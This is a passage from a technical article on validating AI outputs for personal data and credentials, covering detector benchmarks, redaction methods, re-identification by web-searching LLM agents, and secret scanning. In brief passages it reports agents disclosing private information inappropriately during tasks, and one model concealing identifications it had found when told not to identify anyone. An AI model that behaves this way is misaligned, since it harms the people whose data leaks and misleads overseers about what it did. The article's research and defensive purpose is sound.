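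Hsu and Berlin then scored the same detector outputs against both sets of labels. Their own model found 92.3% of the Social Security numbers under the new labels and 23.7% under the original ones. Privacy Filter's recall on email addresses was 99.0% under both, because the two sets of labels rarely differ on them.

The new labels are also open to dispute. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the labels that Hsu and Berlin had removed from the AI4Privacy data, and agreed with the removal in 68% and 72% of cases. Some of the disputed examples contained a number in the format of a Swiss social security number, which many Swiss readers would recognize without explanation. Hsu and Berlin also trained their detector on labels made with the same definitions, which gives it an advantage when it is scored against the new labels. It had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under the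 new labels and in 9 of 14 under the original ones.

Privacy Filter's best score also depends on changes to the labels. Before calculating the F1 score of 0.960, OpenAI left out categories that the model doesn't cover and used rules to remove labels it considered wrong, such as those on "Unknown" and other placeholders. It then had GPT-5.4 review text that Privacy Filter had flagged but the dataset hadn't labelled. GPT-5.4 classified about 10,000 of these spans as missing labels, and human reviewers agreed on all 100 that they checked. No longer counting those spans as errors raised F1 to 0.974, the figure in OpenAI's launch post.

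This second correction could only raise the score, because it removed false alarms without changing the misses. OpenAI also tried reviewing the misses, but left them uncorrected because human reviewers agreed with the model only 85% of the time. Uppala's test on 2,000 examples from PII-Masking-300k gave an exact-span F1 of 0.855, compared with OpenAI's 0.926. The clean-up may explain part of that gap.

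REDACT and Privacy Filter also differ on masked text such as "[NAME]". REDACT counts it as a mention of personal data, but OpenAI trained Privacy Filter to ignore placeholders, which lowers the model's recall on REDACT.

In *Opami founder says ‘your business is none of AI’s business’*, Constantin (2026) reported on 2 December that a new model from the Lisbon company Opami missed 8.3% of private data, compared with 59.5% for Google's tool. The benchmark was Opami's own, and a company that writes both the detector and the test can give both the same definition of private data, even without meaning to. A miss rate also doesn't measure false alarms.

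### A benchmark where every system scored below 0.14

*PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) reports the lowest published scores. Jha merged ten public datasets into one collection with 48 types of personal data and tested eight systems on a sample of 1,398 records. Presidio scored highest, with an F1 of 0.139. Piiranha, a model trained specifically to find personal data, scored 0.046 even though its training data is one of the ten sources. Jha concludes that existing systems work only within the domain they were built for.

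One objection to these figures is that 873 of the 3,383 labelled mentions in the test (26%) are tags for items in company filings, such as revenue and earnings per share. These aren't personal data, and a good detector should ignore them.

The financial tags are a flaw in the benchmark, but they explain little of Presidio's low score. Its published recall of 0.127 means that it found about 430 mentions, none of them financial tags. Excluding those tags leaves 2,510 mentions and raises recall to 430 ÷ 2,510, or 0.171. Precision stays at 0.152, so F1 rises only to about 0.161. Also excluding organisations, companies and miscellaneous names, all of which Presidio missed, raises F1 to about 0.18.

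The way Jha combined the labels probably explains more. The "person" type includes age, height and eye colour, which a name detector isn't designed to flag. The collection also has separate types for "person" and "name", and for "address" and "street address", because the original datasets used different terms. A detection counts only if its type matches exactly, so a detector with a single label for names will be scored wrong on some names even if it finds them all.

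Some of Presidio's results also look implausible. Its F1 was 0.13 on email addresses, which are among the easiest data to find with a pattern. Jha reports that Presidio doesn't cover international bank account numbers (IBANs), but Uppala lists a built-in IBAN recognizer. Jha's software may have lost some correct detections when it converted Presidio's output to the benchmark's labels.

A model can learn PIIBench's labels from examples. The fine-tuned model that scored 0.79 in Tyagi and colleagues' test was based on DeBERTa, as is Piiranha. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because Tyagi and colleagues counted characters and Jha required exact spans, but a gap this large suggests that PIIBench mostly measures how well a system's labels match the benchmark's.

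### Languages and scripts

Uppala's study, published in August 2026, tested Privacy Filter on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages. Its most alarming results come from MultiCoNER, a collection of encyclopedia-style text in which Uppala scored only the names of people:

| Language or script | F1 |
|---|---|
| English | 0.397 |
| Seven languages in Latin script, average | 0.212 |
| Hindi | 0.268 |
| Bengali | 0.198 |
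| Chinese | 0.138 |
| Farsi (Arabic script) | 0.038 |
| Ukrainian (Cyrillic script) | 0.027 |

Uppala advises against using the model on non-Latin scripts. But de Bourcy and colleagues report an F1 of 0.895 for Russian and 0.878 for Arabic on OpenAI's own synthetic tests, so the model can find personal data in both scripts.

Label policy partly explains this contradiction. People in an encyclopedia are mostly public figures, and OpenAI designed Privacy Filter to flag private people. This would lower the score in every language, including English, so it doesn't explain why the score is so much lower in Ukrainian.

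The script doesn't seem to be the main reason either. Italian and Portuguese, which use the Latin alphabet, scored only 0.05 and 0.07. Uppala also tested whether the model does worse when its tokenizer splits words into more pieces. The tokenizer split Farsi words only slightly more than English ones, yet the model almost completely failed on Farsi. It split Bengali words the most, and the model did much better on Bengali. Uppala suspects gaps in the training data, but OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to check this.

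OpenAI's tests show a smaller loss outside English. With short texts that name the type of data just before the value, recall was 0.956 in English and ranged from 0.715 (Turkish) to 0.821 (Korean) in eleven other languages. The model card gives recall of 0.863 for an English set of the same kind and size, so OpenAI may have scored the two comparisons differently. The loss is minor or absent for several western European languages. On customer-support messages, Uppala measured an F1 of 0.596 in English, 0.601 in German, 0.620 in French and 0.645 in Spanish.

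### Kinds of text and kinds of data

A detector's accuracy varies with the subject of the text, even within one language. In Uppala's English tests, Privacy Filter's F1 was 0.855 on PII-Masking-300k, 0.596 on customer support, 0.554 on financial documents and about 0.46 on SPY. Presidio scored lower on all of them, between 0.27 and 0.43. GPT-4o, by contrast, scored higher on the medical texts (0.702) than on PII-Masking-300k (0.543).

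The type of error also changes with the kind of text. On customer-support messages, Privacy Filter found 84% of the personal data, but fewer than half of its flags were correct. On financial documents, 64% of its flags were correct, but it found only 49% of the data. Uppala attributes the misses to personal details in running text, such as employers' names. A threshold chosen for one collection could therefore work poorly on the other.

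Across all the benchmarks, Privacy Filter's F1 averaged 0.78 on email addresses, 0.76 on phone numbers, 0.49 on postal addresses and 0.40 on people's names. Uppala attributes this to email addresses looking much the same everywhere, while names and postal addresses differ between cultures. These averages somewhat overstate the difference between email addresses and names. In the five English collections that Uppala breaks down, the averages are 0.71 and 0.57. On the financial documents, names scored higher than email addresses (0.80 against 0.66).

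Context affects detection accuracy for most types of data, though it makes little difference for email addresses. In OpenAI's tests, a clue before the value raised overall precision from 0.816 to 0.951, in addition to the gain in recall described earlier. A benchmark's score therefore depends partly on how often its texts include such clues. Unusual formatting also tends to lower accuracy.

### Tuning on local examples

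If a low score comes mainly from a difference in label policy, a small number of examples should fix it, because the model only has to learn a new rule for data it can already recognize. De Bourcy and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Privacy Filter on parts of SPY:

| Share of SPY's training data | Precision | Recall | F1 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | 0.795 | 0.545 |
| 1% | 0.888 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
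| 10% | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 |
| 50% | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.983 |

Training on 1% of the data more than doubled precision and raised recall by less than a tenth, as one would expect if the model had learned to ignore everyone except the author. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of label policy, because the examples also taught the model SPY's writing style and odd account numbers. The training and test texts also come from the same collection, so a company with more varied documents would probably gain less.

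Uppala tested how many labelled examples a smaller model, XLM-RoBERTa, needs to beat Privacy Filter as released. XLM-RoBERTa has about a quarter as many parameters. On PII-Masking-300k, it scored 0.634 after training on 100 examples and 0.888 after 500, compared with Privacy Filter's 0.855. It was also ahead after 500 examples on financial documents, and 100 examples were enough for it to beat Privacy Filter on French, German and Spanish customer-support messages.

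In a fair comparison, XLM-RoBERTa would probably need more than 500 examples to pass Privacy Filter. Uppala gave XLM-RoBERTa credit for any overlap with the correct span but required exact positions from Privacy Filter. Only XLM-RoBERTa had training examples from each collection. XLM-RoBERTa also only had to separate personal data from everything else, without naming the type. When it had to name the type too, its score after 100 examples fell to 0.360, although it still passed Privacy Filter within 500 examples.

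The results on SPY's medical texts are harder to reconcile. XLM-RoBERTa needed 1,000 training examples to outscore Privacy Filter there and reached only 0.477 with all 3,592. The fine-tuned Privacy Filter reached 0.962 with a tenth of OpenAI's training data. The different scoring rules can't explain this gap, because Uppala's was lenient towards XLM-RoBERTa, but training time might. Uppala made three passes through the examples, while OpenAI's best result with 10% of the data came on the 39th pass.

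### What to measure before deployment

None of these scores predicts how a detector will perform on a particular company's outputs. De Bourcy and colleagues recommend testing Privacy Filter on text from the intended use, against the company's own policy, and keeping human review for highly sensitive work. The company has to write that policy before it can test. The blender shop, for example, would need to decide whether its helpline number counts as personal data, whether customers may see their own phone numbers, and how to handle a bare number that might be an account number.

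The false-alarm rate should be measured on the company's ordinary traffic, because benchmarks contain far more personal data than most real outputs. Hsu and Berlin measured it on 100,000 real chatbot conversations. For each detector and type of data, they chose the lowest threshold that wrongly flagged no more than 0.1% of conversations, then measured recall. At those thresholds, NVIDIA's GLiNER model found 98% of the email addresses in the AI4Privacy data but only 49% of the Social Security numbers, even under the new labels.

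Even with a limit of 0.1% per type, a detector covering 12 types could wrongly flag up to 1.2% of conversations. If the same rate applied to the shop's million outputs, there would be up to 12,000 false alarms. Confirming a rate as low as 0.1% also takes a large sample. If a detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 clean outputs, the shop can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. With the same result on 300 clean outputs, it could only rule out rates above 1%.

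Recall is harder to measure because real leaks are rare. If 0.5% of the shop's outputs leak something, a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 of them to find 100 leaks. The shop could instead insert invented names, numbers and addresses into real outputs and count how many the detector finds. This is much quicker, but it tests only the kinds of leak someone thought to insert, so a random sample of unflagged outputs is worth reading too.

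The shop should calculate recall separately for each language and type of data, since a good average can hide a type that the detector almost always misses. If the detector finds 95 of 100 inserted phone numbers, its true recall for phone numbers is probably between 89% and 98%. With only 20 examples, the range would be far too wide to show which of two detectors is better.

The score should also match what the validator does. If it redacts, the score should count the replies in which any part of a name or number remains visible. If it treats some types of data differently from others, labelling errors matter too. In one of Hsu and Berlin's examples, a GLiNER model found a German customer's card number but labelled it as a phone number. A validator that blocks card numbers and only logs phone numbers would have let the card number through.

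## Redacting personal data and what stays identifiable

Once a detector has found a span, a validator can hide it in several ways. Suppose the blender shop's assistant summarises an old support ticket for a repair firm and writes "Ben Morgan asked Ana Ruiz to call him on +1 202-555-0142 about the blender." The usual methods turn this into:

| Method | Result | What the reader loses | What an outsider can still learn |
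|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | `asked to call him on about the blender.` | The people, the number and the grammar | That somebody wanted a call |
| Typed placeholder | `[PERSON] asked [PERSON] to call him on [PHONE] about the blender.` | Which person is which | What kind of data is missing, and where |
| Partial mask | `B. M. asked A. R. to call him on +1 ***-***-0142 about the blender.` | Little, if the reader already knows both people | Initials and four digits, often enough to confirm a guess |
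| Hash | `9c41e0 asked 5d7b22 to call him on e03fa8 about the blender.` | The people and the number | Any value the outsider can find by trial |
| Substitute | `Tom Hale asked Joan Price to call him on +1 202-555-0187 about the blender.` | The true values, with no sign that they are missing | Nothing about the three values |

A hash function turns a string into a code and always gives the same code for the same string. Nobody can run it backwards, but an outsider can hash every possible phone number and look for a match. There are at most ten billion ten-digit numbers, so at a billion hashes per second the search takes at most ten seconds. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this, as long as the key stays secret.

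Hashes, substitutes and numbered placeholders such as `[PERSON_1]` let a reader follow one person through a long text. But if the shop gives Ben Morgan the same code in every ticket, an outsider who identifies him in one ticket can identify him in all of them.

A program can reverse substitutions if it keeps a list of them. This works when text goes out to a model or an analyst and then comes back. It doesn't work for the shop's final answer to a customer, because reversing the substitution would restore the leak, and keeping it would give the customer a realistic but false phone number.

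### Placeholders against realistic substitutes

SurrogateShield, Jathanna's program from June 2026, hides personal data from the company that runs the model by replacing each detected value with an invented one of the same type. A card number, for example, becomes another number that passes the Luhn check. The program keeps the list of swaps in an encrypted file on the user's device and uses it to restore the originals when the answer arrives.

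To restore the original names, the program first searches the answer for the full substitute, such as "Ashley Wise". It searches for "Ashley" or "Wise" alone only if the full name doesn't appear, since otherwise it might alter an unrelated "Ashley County". If an answer used the full name once and "Ms Wise" later, the later mention would therefore keep the false surname. Jathanna found no failed restorations in 1,124 synthetic queries.

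Jathanna compared the substitutes with Presidio's placeholders using BERTScore, which uses a language model's vectors to measure how similar two texts are. The queries with substitutes scored 94.85% against the originals, and those with placeholders scored 81.59%. Jathanna then tested whether Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, could recover 196 hidden values from 100 queries. It recovered none of the values replaced by substitutes and three of those replaced by placeholders (one name and two places).

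Both results are weak evidence. BERTScore compared the queries, not the answers they produced, and an invented name is bound to resemble a real name more than `[PERSON]` does. Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) found in *Redakto* that, under several redaction strategies, legal and medical texts stayed about as useful as the originals for the tasks tested. All three of the attack's recoveries came from text with placeholders, but that would happen one time in eight even if both methods were equally safe.

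Some questions need a real location. When a user asks which pharmacies are open near a street address, SurrogateShield keeps the street and shifts the house number by two to eight. It replaces the location completely if the query mentions a sensitive topic such as HIV or domestic violence.

### Redacting a fine-tuned model's answers

SurrogateShield protects what users send, while *CTIGuardian* (Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues, 2025) tests redaction on what a model writes. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7B on two collections of text about cyberattacks, APTQA and CTI-MITRE. Both contained email addresses, IP addresses, domain names, port numbers and software versions. Many of these aren't personal data, but a model can memorise and repeat them in the same way. The researchers removed the sensitive items from passages of the training text, then had the models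 continue those passages. The models reproduced between 12% and 22% of the sensitive items in each category word for word.

They then compared two defences. In the first, Presidio replaced sensitive items with placeholders, using extra patterns for port numbers, software versions and disguised addresses. In the second, called CTIGuardian, another language model refused prompts that seemed to seek sensitive data and rewrote the remaining answers so that no gap showed. It might turn the note about Ben Morgan into "A customer asked for a call about the blender." With GPT-4o mini in this role, the share of sensitive items that leaked fell as follows:

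| Item | APTQA, before | APTQA, after | CTI-MITRE, before | CTI-MITRE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP addresses | 13.5% | 0% | 12.2% | 0% |
| Email addresses | 13.6% | 0% | 12.9% | 0% |
| Domain names | 15.5% | 0% | 21.9% | 1.4% |
| Port numbers | 19.2% | 1.9% | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| Software versions | 19.4% | 6.7% | 20.4% | 5.4% |

Presidio let more through than CTIGuardian in every category. It missed unusual spellings such as "(at)hotmail(dot)com", which the language model recognised after seeing a few examples of other disguises. But the comparison favours CTIGuardian, because it could refuse a prompt while Presidio had to clean every answer. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from better redaction.

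Presidio appeared to preserve the text better. On APTQA, its outputs were 99.9% similar in meaning to the originals, compared with 97.6% for GPT-4o mini, and kept far more of the exact wording. But missed detections raise the similarity score, since a redactor that changed nothing would score 100%.

Rewriting with GPT-4o mini took an average of 1.23 seconds per answer, while Jathanna measured about 0.02 seconds per query for Presidio on a laptop-class processor. Rewriting can also remove details that readers need. In one example, it replaced a list of attackers' addresses with "several IP addresses", so a security analyst could not use the answer to block them.

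### Identifying people from what is left

Even perfect detection and redaction may not make a text anonymous. Suppose another ticket contains this message:

> I'm a pharmacist in Eastmere. The blender came the week our shop was robbed, so I only opened it a month later.

The text contains no name, number or street address. But if Eastmere has 6,000 inhabitants, perhaps six of them are pharmacists. Two work at the shop that was robbed, and the local newspaper interviewed one of them about a ruined week. Combining these facts, each of which fits many people, narrows the candidates to one or two. Masking the town offers limited protection, because a news search for pharmacy robberies that week would probably return a short list.

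More ordinary facts can also identify people when combined. In the best-known case, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that ZIP code, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of the US population. SurrogateShield warns users about this combination and nine others, but no list can cover every robbery or unusual job. Jathanna gives the example of a user who mentions being the only radiologist at a particular hospital.

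In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about AI at work, with some details redacted. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected 24 in which scientists discussed published work, and used a language model with web search to link six of them to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes, whereas searches like this used to take an investigator hours. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

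Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran a larger test on 338 users of the forum Hacker News. They summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and other direct identifiers. Their agent, a language model that could search the web, correctly named 226 users (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and gave no answer for the rest. It cost between $1 and $4 per person. All of these users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, which let the researchers check the agent's answers, but such users are probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous.

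#### What better redaction costs

In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) measured the trade-off between privacy and retained information on 53 of Anthropic's interviews. They redacted each interview in several ways and had three models with web search try to identify the speaker. They also checked how many combinations of facts, such as a person's background together with an opinion, a reader could still recover.

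| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a language model, detailed prompt | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite by a language model, short prompt | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

In AURA, the researchers' own method, a model with web search first lists the details that could identify the particular speaker. Another model rewrites the text until it can no longer infer those details. AURA then drafts several replacements for the changed passages and chooses the one that reveals least, breaking ties by how much content each keeps. It protected far more speakers than Presidio did but lost about a quarter of the content, and the details that identify someone are often the ones that make the text worth reading.

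These rates apply to hard cases, because Li and colleagues chose the 53 interviews after an earlier attack had identified their speakers. These interviews make up about 4% of the full collection.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, built a test in October 2026 with known answers. They generated 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and removed names and other direct identifiers. For a sample of 143 interviews, they compared several further protections against twelve attacking setups:

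| Protection | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| None beyond the first redaction | 75.1% |
| Presidio | 62.0% |
| Presidio, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| False values for identifying details | 34.2% |
| An instruction telling the attacking model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters because most of what it looks for had already been removed. The strongest attacker, the open-weight model Kimi K3, still identified 85.3% of the speakers. A role, a project and a time span, expressed in ordinary words, were often enough to identify someone. Substituting false values worked better, but some reasoning models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still identified the right person.

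The instruction gives the lowest average, but an attacker can leave it out. It also hid identifications more often than it prevented them. Gemini 3.1 Pro never named a speaker under the instruction, even though its searches had returned the speaker's name in 62% of cases.

The sample again included only interviews that at least one setup had already solved. When Wen and Li attacked all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Most redacted texts probably remain anonymous to a stranger with a search engine, but a colleague or neighbour would recognise the pharmacist in Eastmere without searching.

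### Pseudonymised and anonymous data in EU law

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, treats data as pseudonymised if linking them to a person requires extra information that someone keeps separately, such as a list of substitutes. The law doesn't apply to anonymous data, which don't relate to an identified or identifiable person. Under the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the EDPB, the board of European data-protection authorities, the test is whether someone could single the person out using means "reasonably likely to be used".

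In September 2025, the EU's highest court held that pseudonymised data aren't automatically personal data for every recipient. The case concerned survey responses that a public body had sent to the consultancy Deloitte. According to the law firm William Fry, Deloitte received only coded responses and had no access to the key.

If the blender shop replaces names in its tickets and keeps the list of replacements, the tickets are still personal data for the shop. They are also personal data for a model provider that processes them on the shop's behalf, because the EDPB's draft guidelines apply the client's perspective to such a provider. For an independent research group without the list, the tickets might be anonymous, but probably not if they still mention the robbery. The guidelines aren't final, and the EDPB took comments on them until 30 October 2026.

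### When disclosure is the right answer

Validators can also redact too much. Suppose a customer asks where the shop is sending the replacement blender, and the assistant answers "14 Mill Lane, Eastmere". If that is the customer's own address, the answer is correct, and changing it to `[ADDRESS]` removes the information the customer asked for. If the address came from another customer's ticket, the answer is a leak. As with the phone number in the blender answer, the text alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

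The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a theory in 2004 that explains the difference. Contextual integrity holds that privacy doesn't mean secrecy. It means that information moves in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it. To judge a disclosure, one has to know who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. In each case below, the shop discloses the same customer's address:

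| Recipient | Terms | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | To confirm the delivery | Yes |
| The courier | To make the delivery | Yes |
| Another customer | None | No |
| An advertiser | Sold without the customer's consent | No |

One proposal is to compare the output with the data the user is authorised to see. The validator would find each name, number or address, convert it to a standard format and look it up in the customer's account and on a list of public contact details. In the original blender answer, it would accept the public helpline number and reject the other customer's number.

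This could greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose that, of the shop's million outputs, 100,000 contain only the customer's own details and 5,000 contain somebody else's. A perfect detector of personal data would flag all 105,000, but fewer than 5% of those would be leaks. If matching cleared 98% of the legitimate outputs and none of the leaks, 7,000 flagged outputs would remain, and 71% of them would be leaks.

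Matching has gaps. If a customer sends a blender to their sister, the validator will redact the sister's address because it isn't in the customer's account. The shop could also allow anything the customer has typed in the conversation, but then somebody could ask whether Ben Morgan lives at 14 Mill Lane, and the validator would pass an answer that confirms the address. A plain "yes" would pass under either rule because it contains nothing to match. So would the remark that a pharmacist had the same fault in the week of the robbery.

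The validator also has to check the output against the recipient's permissions. A support employee may be allowed to see every customer's address, so a check against the employee's own permissions would approve a draft email that sends one customer's address to another customer.

Keeping the stranger's data out of the prompt is safer. If the shop's software could fetch only public pages and the current customer's records, the model would never have received the old ticket. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes AirGapAgent, a 2024 defence that similarly limits an agent to the data its task requires.

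This is harder for an assistant that works across someone's email, calendar and files. The user is authorised to see everything there, so the risk is in what the assistant sends to other people. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested fifteen agents that operate a computer across such applications. Twelve of them disclosed something inappropriate in more than half of the scenarios, and several of the most capable were among the worst. In these tests, mitigations that required no retraining cut leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points, while the agents' usefulness scores rose by 16 to 23 points.

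A developer could also have a second model review each message, with the recipient and purpose in its prompt. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) cites earlier research on the gap between how models judge a disclosure and how they act as agents. A model may therefore recognise that a disclosure is inappropriate when asked and still make it during a task, which is a reason to run the review as a separate step.

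## Finding passwords, keys and other credentials

A working password or key almost never belongs in an answer, unlike a customer's address, which can be the right answer for one reader and a leak for another. A credential detector therefore mostly has to decide whether a string is a real credential. This is difficult because many harmless strings look like keys and some real passwords look like ordinary words.

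Most tools for finding credentials come from software development, where programmers often leave keys in code by mistake. GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, used its own detectors to count 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, cite the company's earlier figure of 23.8 million for 2024 and caution that detection doesn't show that a key was live. The newer GitGuardian report puts 2024 at only 21 million, presumably because the company has changed what it counts.

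### Provider formats

Many companies give their keys a fixed format. An AWS key identifier starts with AKIA, followed by 16 capital letters or digits. *Guide to secret scanning* (Robertson and Kosinski, 2026) gives this as the pattern `AKIA[0-9A-Z]{16}`. The prefix makes accidental matches rare, since only about one in 1.7 million (36⁴) random strings of capital letters and digits starts with it. The identifier works only with a 40-character secret, which has no fixed prefix and is much harder to recognise.

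A pattern also has to define where a key ends, and this causes errors. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, placed fake keys in different surroundings, such as quotation marks, function calls and web addresses. Version 8.21.2 of Gitleaks, a popular open-source scanner, found an AWS key in quotation marks but missed it in brackets, as in `f(AKIA…)`. Its rule allowed only a few characters after the key, including quotation marks, spaces and semicolons, so it missed six of the nine key types it could otherwise detect whenever a comma, closing bracket or question mark came next. The rule doesn't allow a full stop either, so this version would probably also miss a key at the end of a sentence, which is rare in code but could easily occur in a model's answer.

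Mishra's own scanner had a different fault. Some of its rules required a word boundary after the key, meaning a point where a letter, digit or underscore meets any other kind of character. There is no such boundary between a hyphen and a quotation mark, so a rule for fixed-length keys misses a key that ends in a hyphen when a quotation mark follows. This affects one in 64 keys from the email service SendGrid, assuming all 64 permitted characters are equally likely. Rules for variable-length keys usually drop the hyphen and report a shortened key. Mishra's first repair fixed these cases but made two rules miss keys they had previously found, so it's worth rerunning every test after changing a pattern.

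### Keywords and entropy

Passwords and many keys have no recognisable format, so a scanner can instead look for a nearby word such as "password", "secret" or "token". When de Bourcy and colleagues tested such clues, Privacy Filter detected 71% of credentials with a clue before the value, 42% with a clue after it and 36% with none. In all three cases, almost everything it flagged was correct.

Keywords can also distort a test. Mishra first stored every fake key in a variable called `SECRET`. A general rule matched that name, so the scanner appeared to detect every key, which hid the failures of the rules for particular keys. Those failures showed up after Mishra renamed the variable `cfg_value`.

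Another signal is how random a string looks. Scanners usually measure this with Shannon entropy, which is high when a string uses many different characters about equally often:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) log₂ *p*(*c*),

where *p*(*c*) is the share of the string that consists of character *c*. In "password", the letter "s" accounts for 2/8 of the characters and each of the six other letters for 1/8. Since log₂(2/8) = −2 and log₂(1/8) = −3,

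*H* = (2/8 × 2) + 6 × (1/8 × 3) = 0.5 + 2.25 = 2.75 bits per character.

Other strings compare as follows:

| String | Bits per character | Credential? |
|---|---|---|
| `password` | 2.75 | Yes, if someone uses it |
| `Summer2026!` | 3.10 | Yes, if someone uses it |
| `documentation` | 3.24 | No |
| A random key of 32 hexadecimal digits | About 3.7 | Yes |
| A commit hash of 40 hexadecimal digits | About 3.7 | No |

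A commit hash identifies a version of some code, and anyone can see it in a public repository. Its digits look as random as those of a hexadecimal key, so entropy can't separate the two. A threshold of 3.5 would flag both the hash and the key but miss both passwords. Lowering it to 2.7 would catch the passwords, but it would also flag "documentation" and many other long words.

A string of *n* characters can't have an entropy above log₂ *n* bits per character, so even a random eight-character password scores at most 3. The formula also ignores character order, so "abcde" gets the highest possible score for five characters, although Robertson and Kosinski use it as an example of an extremely low-entropy string. Scanners therefore need a separate rule for obvious sequences. Entropy is most useful as a second test on strings already selected by format or keyword.

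### Known secrets, decoys and live checks

A company has a record of many of the credentials it wants to protect, often in a password vault, so a validator can search every output for those exact strings. This finds passwords that have no fixed format and ignores sample keys. False matches are practically impossible for long random keys.

The main risk is that the validator needs access to every secret it searches for, so anyone who breaks into it could steal them all. Storing keyed hashes instead of the secrets reduces this risk, as long as the company keeps the hashing key in a separate, protected system. The validator then has to hash every stretch of text of the right length. For 40-character secrets and a 2,000-character answer, that means 1,961 hashes, and each additional secret length requires another pass.

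Exact matching misses keys that the model has encoded, shortened or split across lines, as well as any credential that isn't on the list, such as a newly created key. It also blocks harmless text when a password is a common word. If an employee's password is "sunshine", the validator will block an answer about solar panels that mentions sunshine. Blocking can also help an attacker, who could ask the model to repeat likely passwords one at a time and see which ones the validator blocks. This could work for a guessable password like "Summer2026!", but not for a random 40-character key. Exact matching is therefore safest for long, random secrets.

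A decoy credential, or honeytoken, is a fake that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The blender shop could put one on its internal page about return labels. If the decoy appeared in an answer, the shop would know the model had copied from that page. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a system that searches an agent's outputs for such decoys. The paper's tests include decoys that the agent has reversed, encoded or leaked in small pieces over a 20-turn conversation, which a simple search would miss.

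A search for a decoy misses any leak that contains the real key but not the decoy. The model might also mistake the decoy for the working key and give it to an employee who needs the real one. Decoys work better as an alarm alongside other checks than as the only filter.

Some scanners test whether a key works by sending it to its provider in a simple request. This separates live keys from expired ones more reliably than any feature of the text can. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Only 2,117 of them, about 9%, were valid.

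Live checks have several risks. The key may belong to someone who never gave permission for its use. If the scanner misidentifies the provider, it sends a working key to the wrong company. Testing a decoy key can trigger its alarm. The request also delays the answer, and the validator needs a rule for when the provider doesn't respond. Even a clear rejection doesn't prove that the key is harmless, since some keys work only from certain network addresses. Many passwords belong to internal systems that the scanner can't reach. A cautious validator would block the answer first and check only keys for accounts owned by the company running it.

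### Using a language model to judge candidates

Patterns broad enough to find most credentials also match many harmless strings. A common solution is to use patterns to find candidates, then use a language model to classify each one in context.

*Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) tested this on code from 818 public GitHub repositories. In an existing dataset, 761 patterns had matched 97,479 strings, and human reviewers had labelled 15,084 of them as real secrets, so the patterns alone had a precision of about 15%. The researchers gave a model each candidate string with a 200-character window of surrounding code and asked whether the string was a secret.

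Their test set contained 1,500 secrets and 1,500 harmless strings. Secrets were much rarer among the original candidates, so the last column below recalculates precision for that mix, assuming the same error rates:

| Second stage | Secrets missed | False alarms | Precision in the test | Precision at the original mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (patterns alone) | 0 | 1,500 | 50% | 15% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 205 | 278 | 82% | 46% |
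| GPT-4o, several examples | 80 | 102 | 93% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3, several examples | 17 | 388 | 79% | 41% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 37 | 4 | 99.7% | 98.5% |

The fine-tuned model had an F1 of 0.985, compared with 0.939 for GPT-4o prompted with examples. It's small enough to run on a company's own hardware, so the company doesn't have to send possible secrets to an outside provider. Each judgement took about 0.19 seconds on a high-end consumer graphics card.

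The result probably overstates performance somewhat. Rahman and colleagues drew the training and test examples at random from the same pool, so code from one repository could appear in both sets. The test also excludes secrets that the patterns never matched. If patterns find 80% of the credentials in a text and the second stage keeps 97.5% of those, overall recall is only 78%.

Some of the 37 misses were long private keys that didn't fit in the model's input. Others were arguably correct, because the dataset labels certain public keys as secrets. In a login function, the model classed the username "user123" and the password "password" as harmless. Rahman and colleagues count this as a success because the strings lack the randomness of real secrets. But people do use such passwords, so the second stage can miss the same weak passwords that an entropy check misses.

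GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes a similar change to the company's own scanner in 2026. The scanner uses patterns to find keys with known formats and AI to find passwords and other secrets that have no known format. To verify the AI's candidates, software now extracts a few facts about how the file uses each value, such as whether the code assigns it to a variable and later passes that variable to a database or puts it in an authentication header. A language model then judges from those facts whether the value is a secret. *Argus* (2025) also examines references elsewhere in the project.

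GitHub reports a 75.76% reduction in alerts that customers had confirmed as false, compared with a target of 65%. The post describes the test set as "hundreds" of alerts in one place and as 1,500 in another. The set contained only false alarms, so the test couldn't show whether the new step also dismissed real secrets. GitHub says that detection remained strong but gives no figure.

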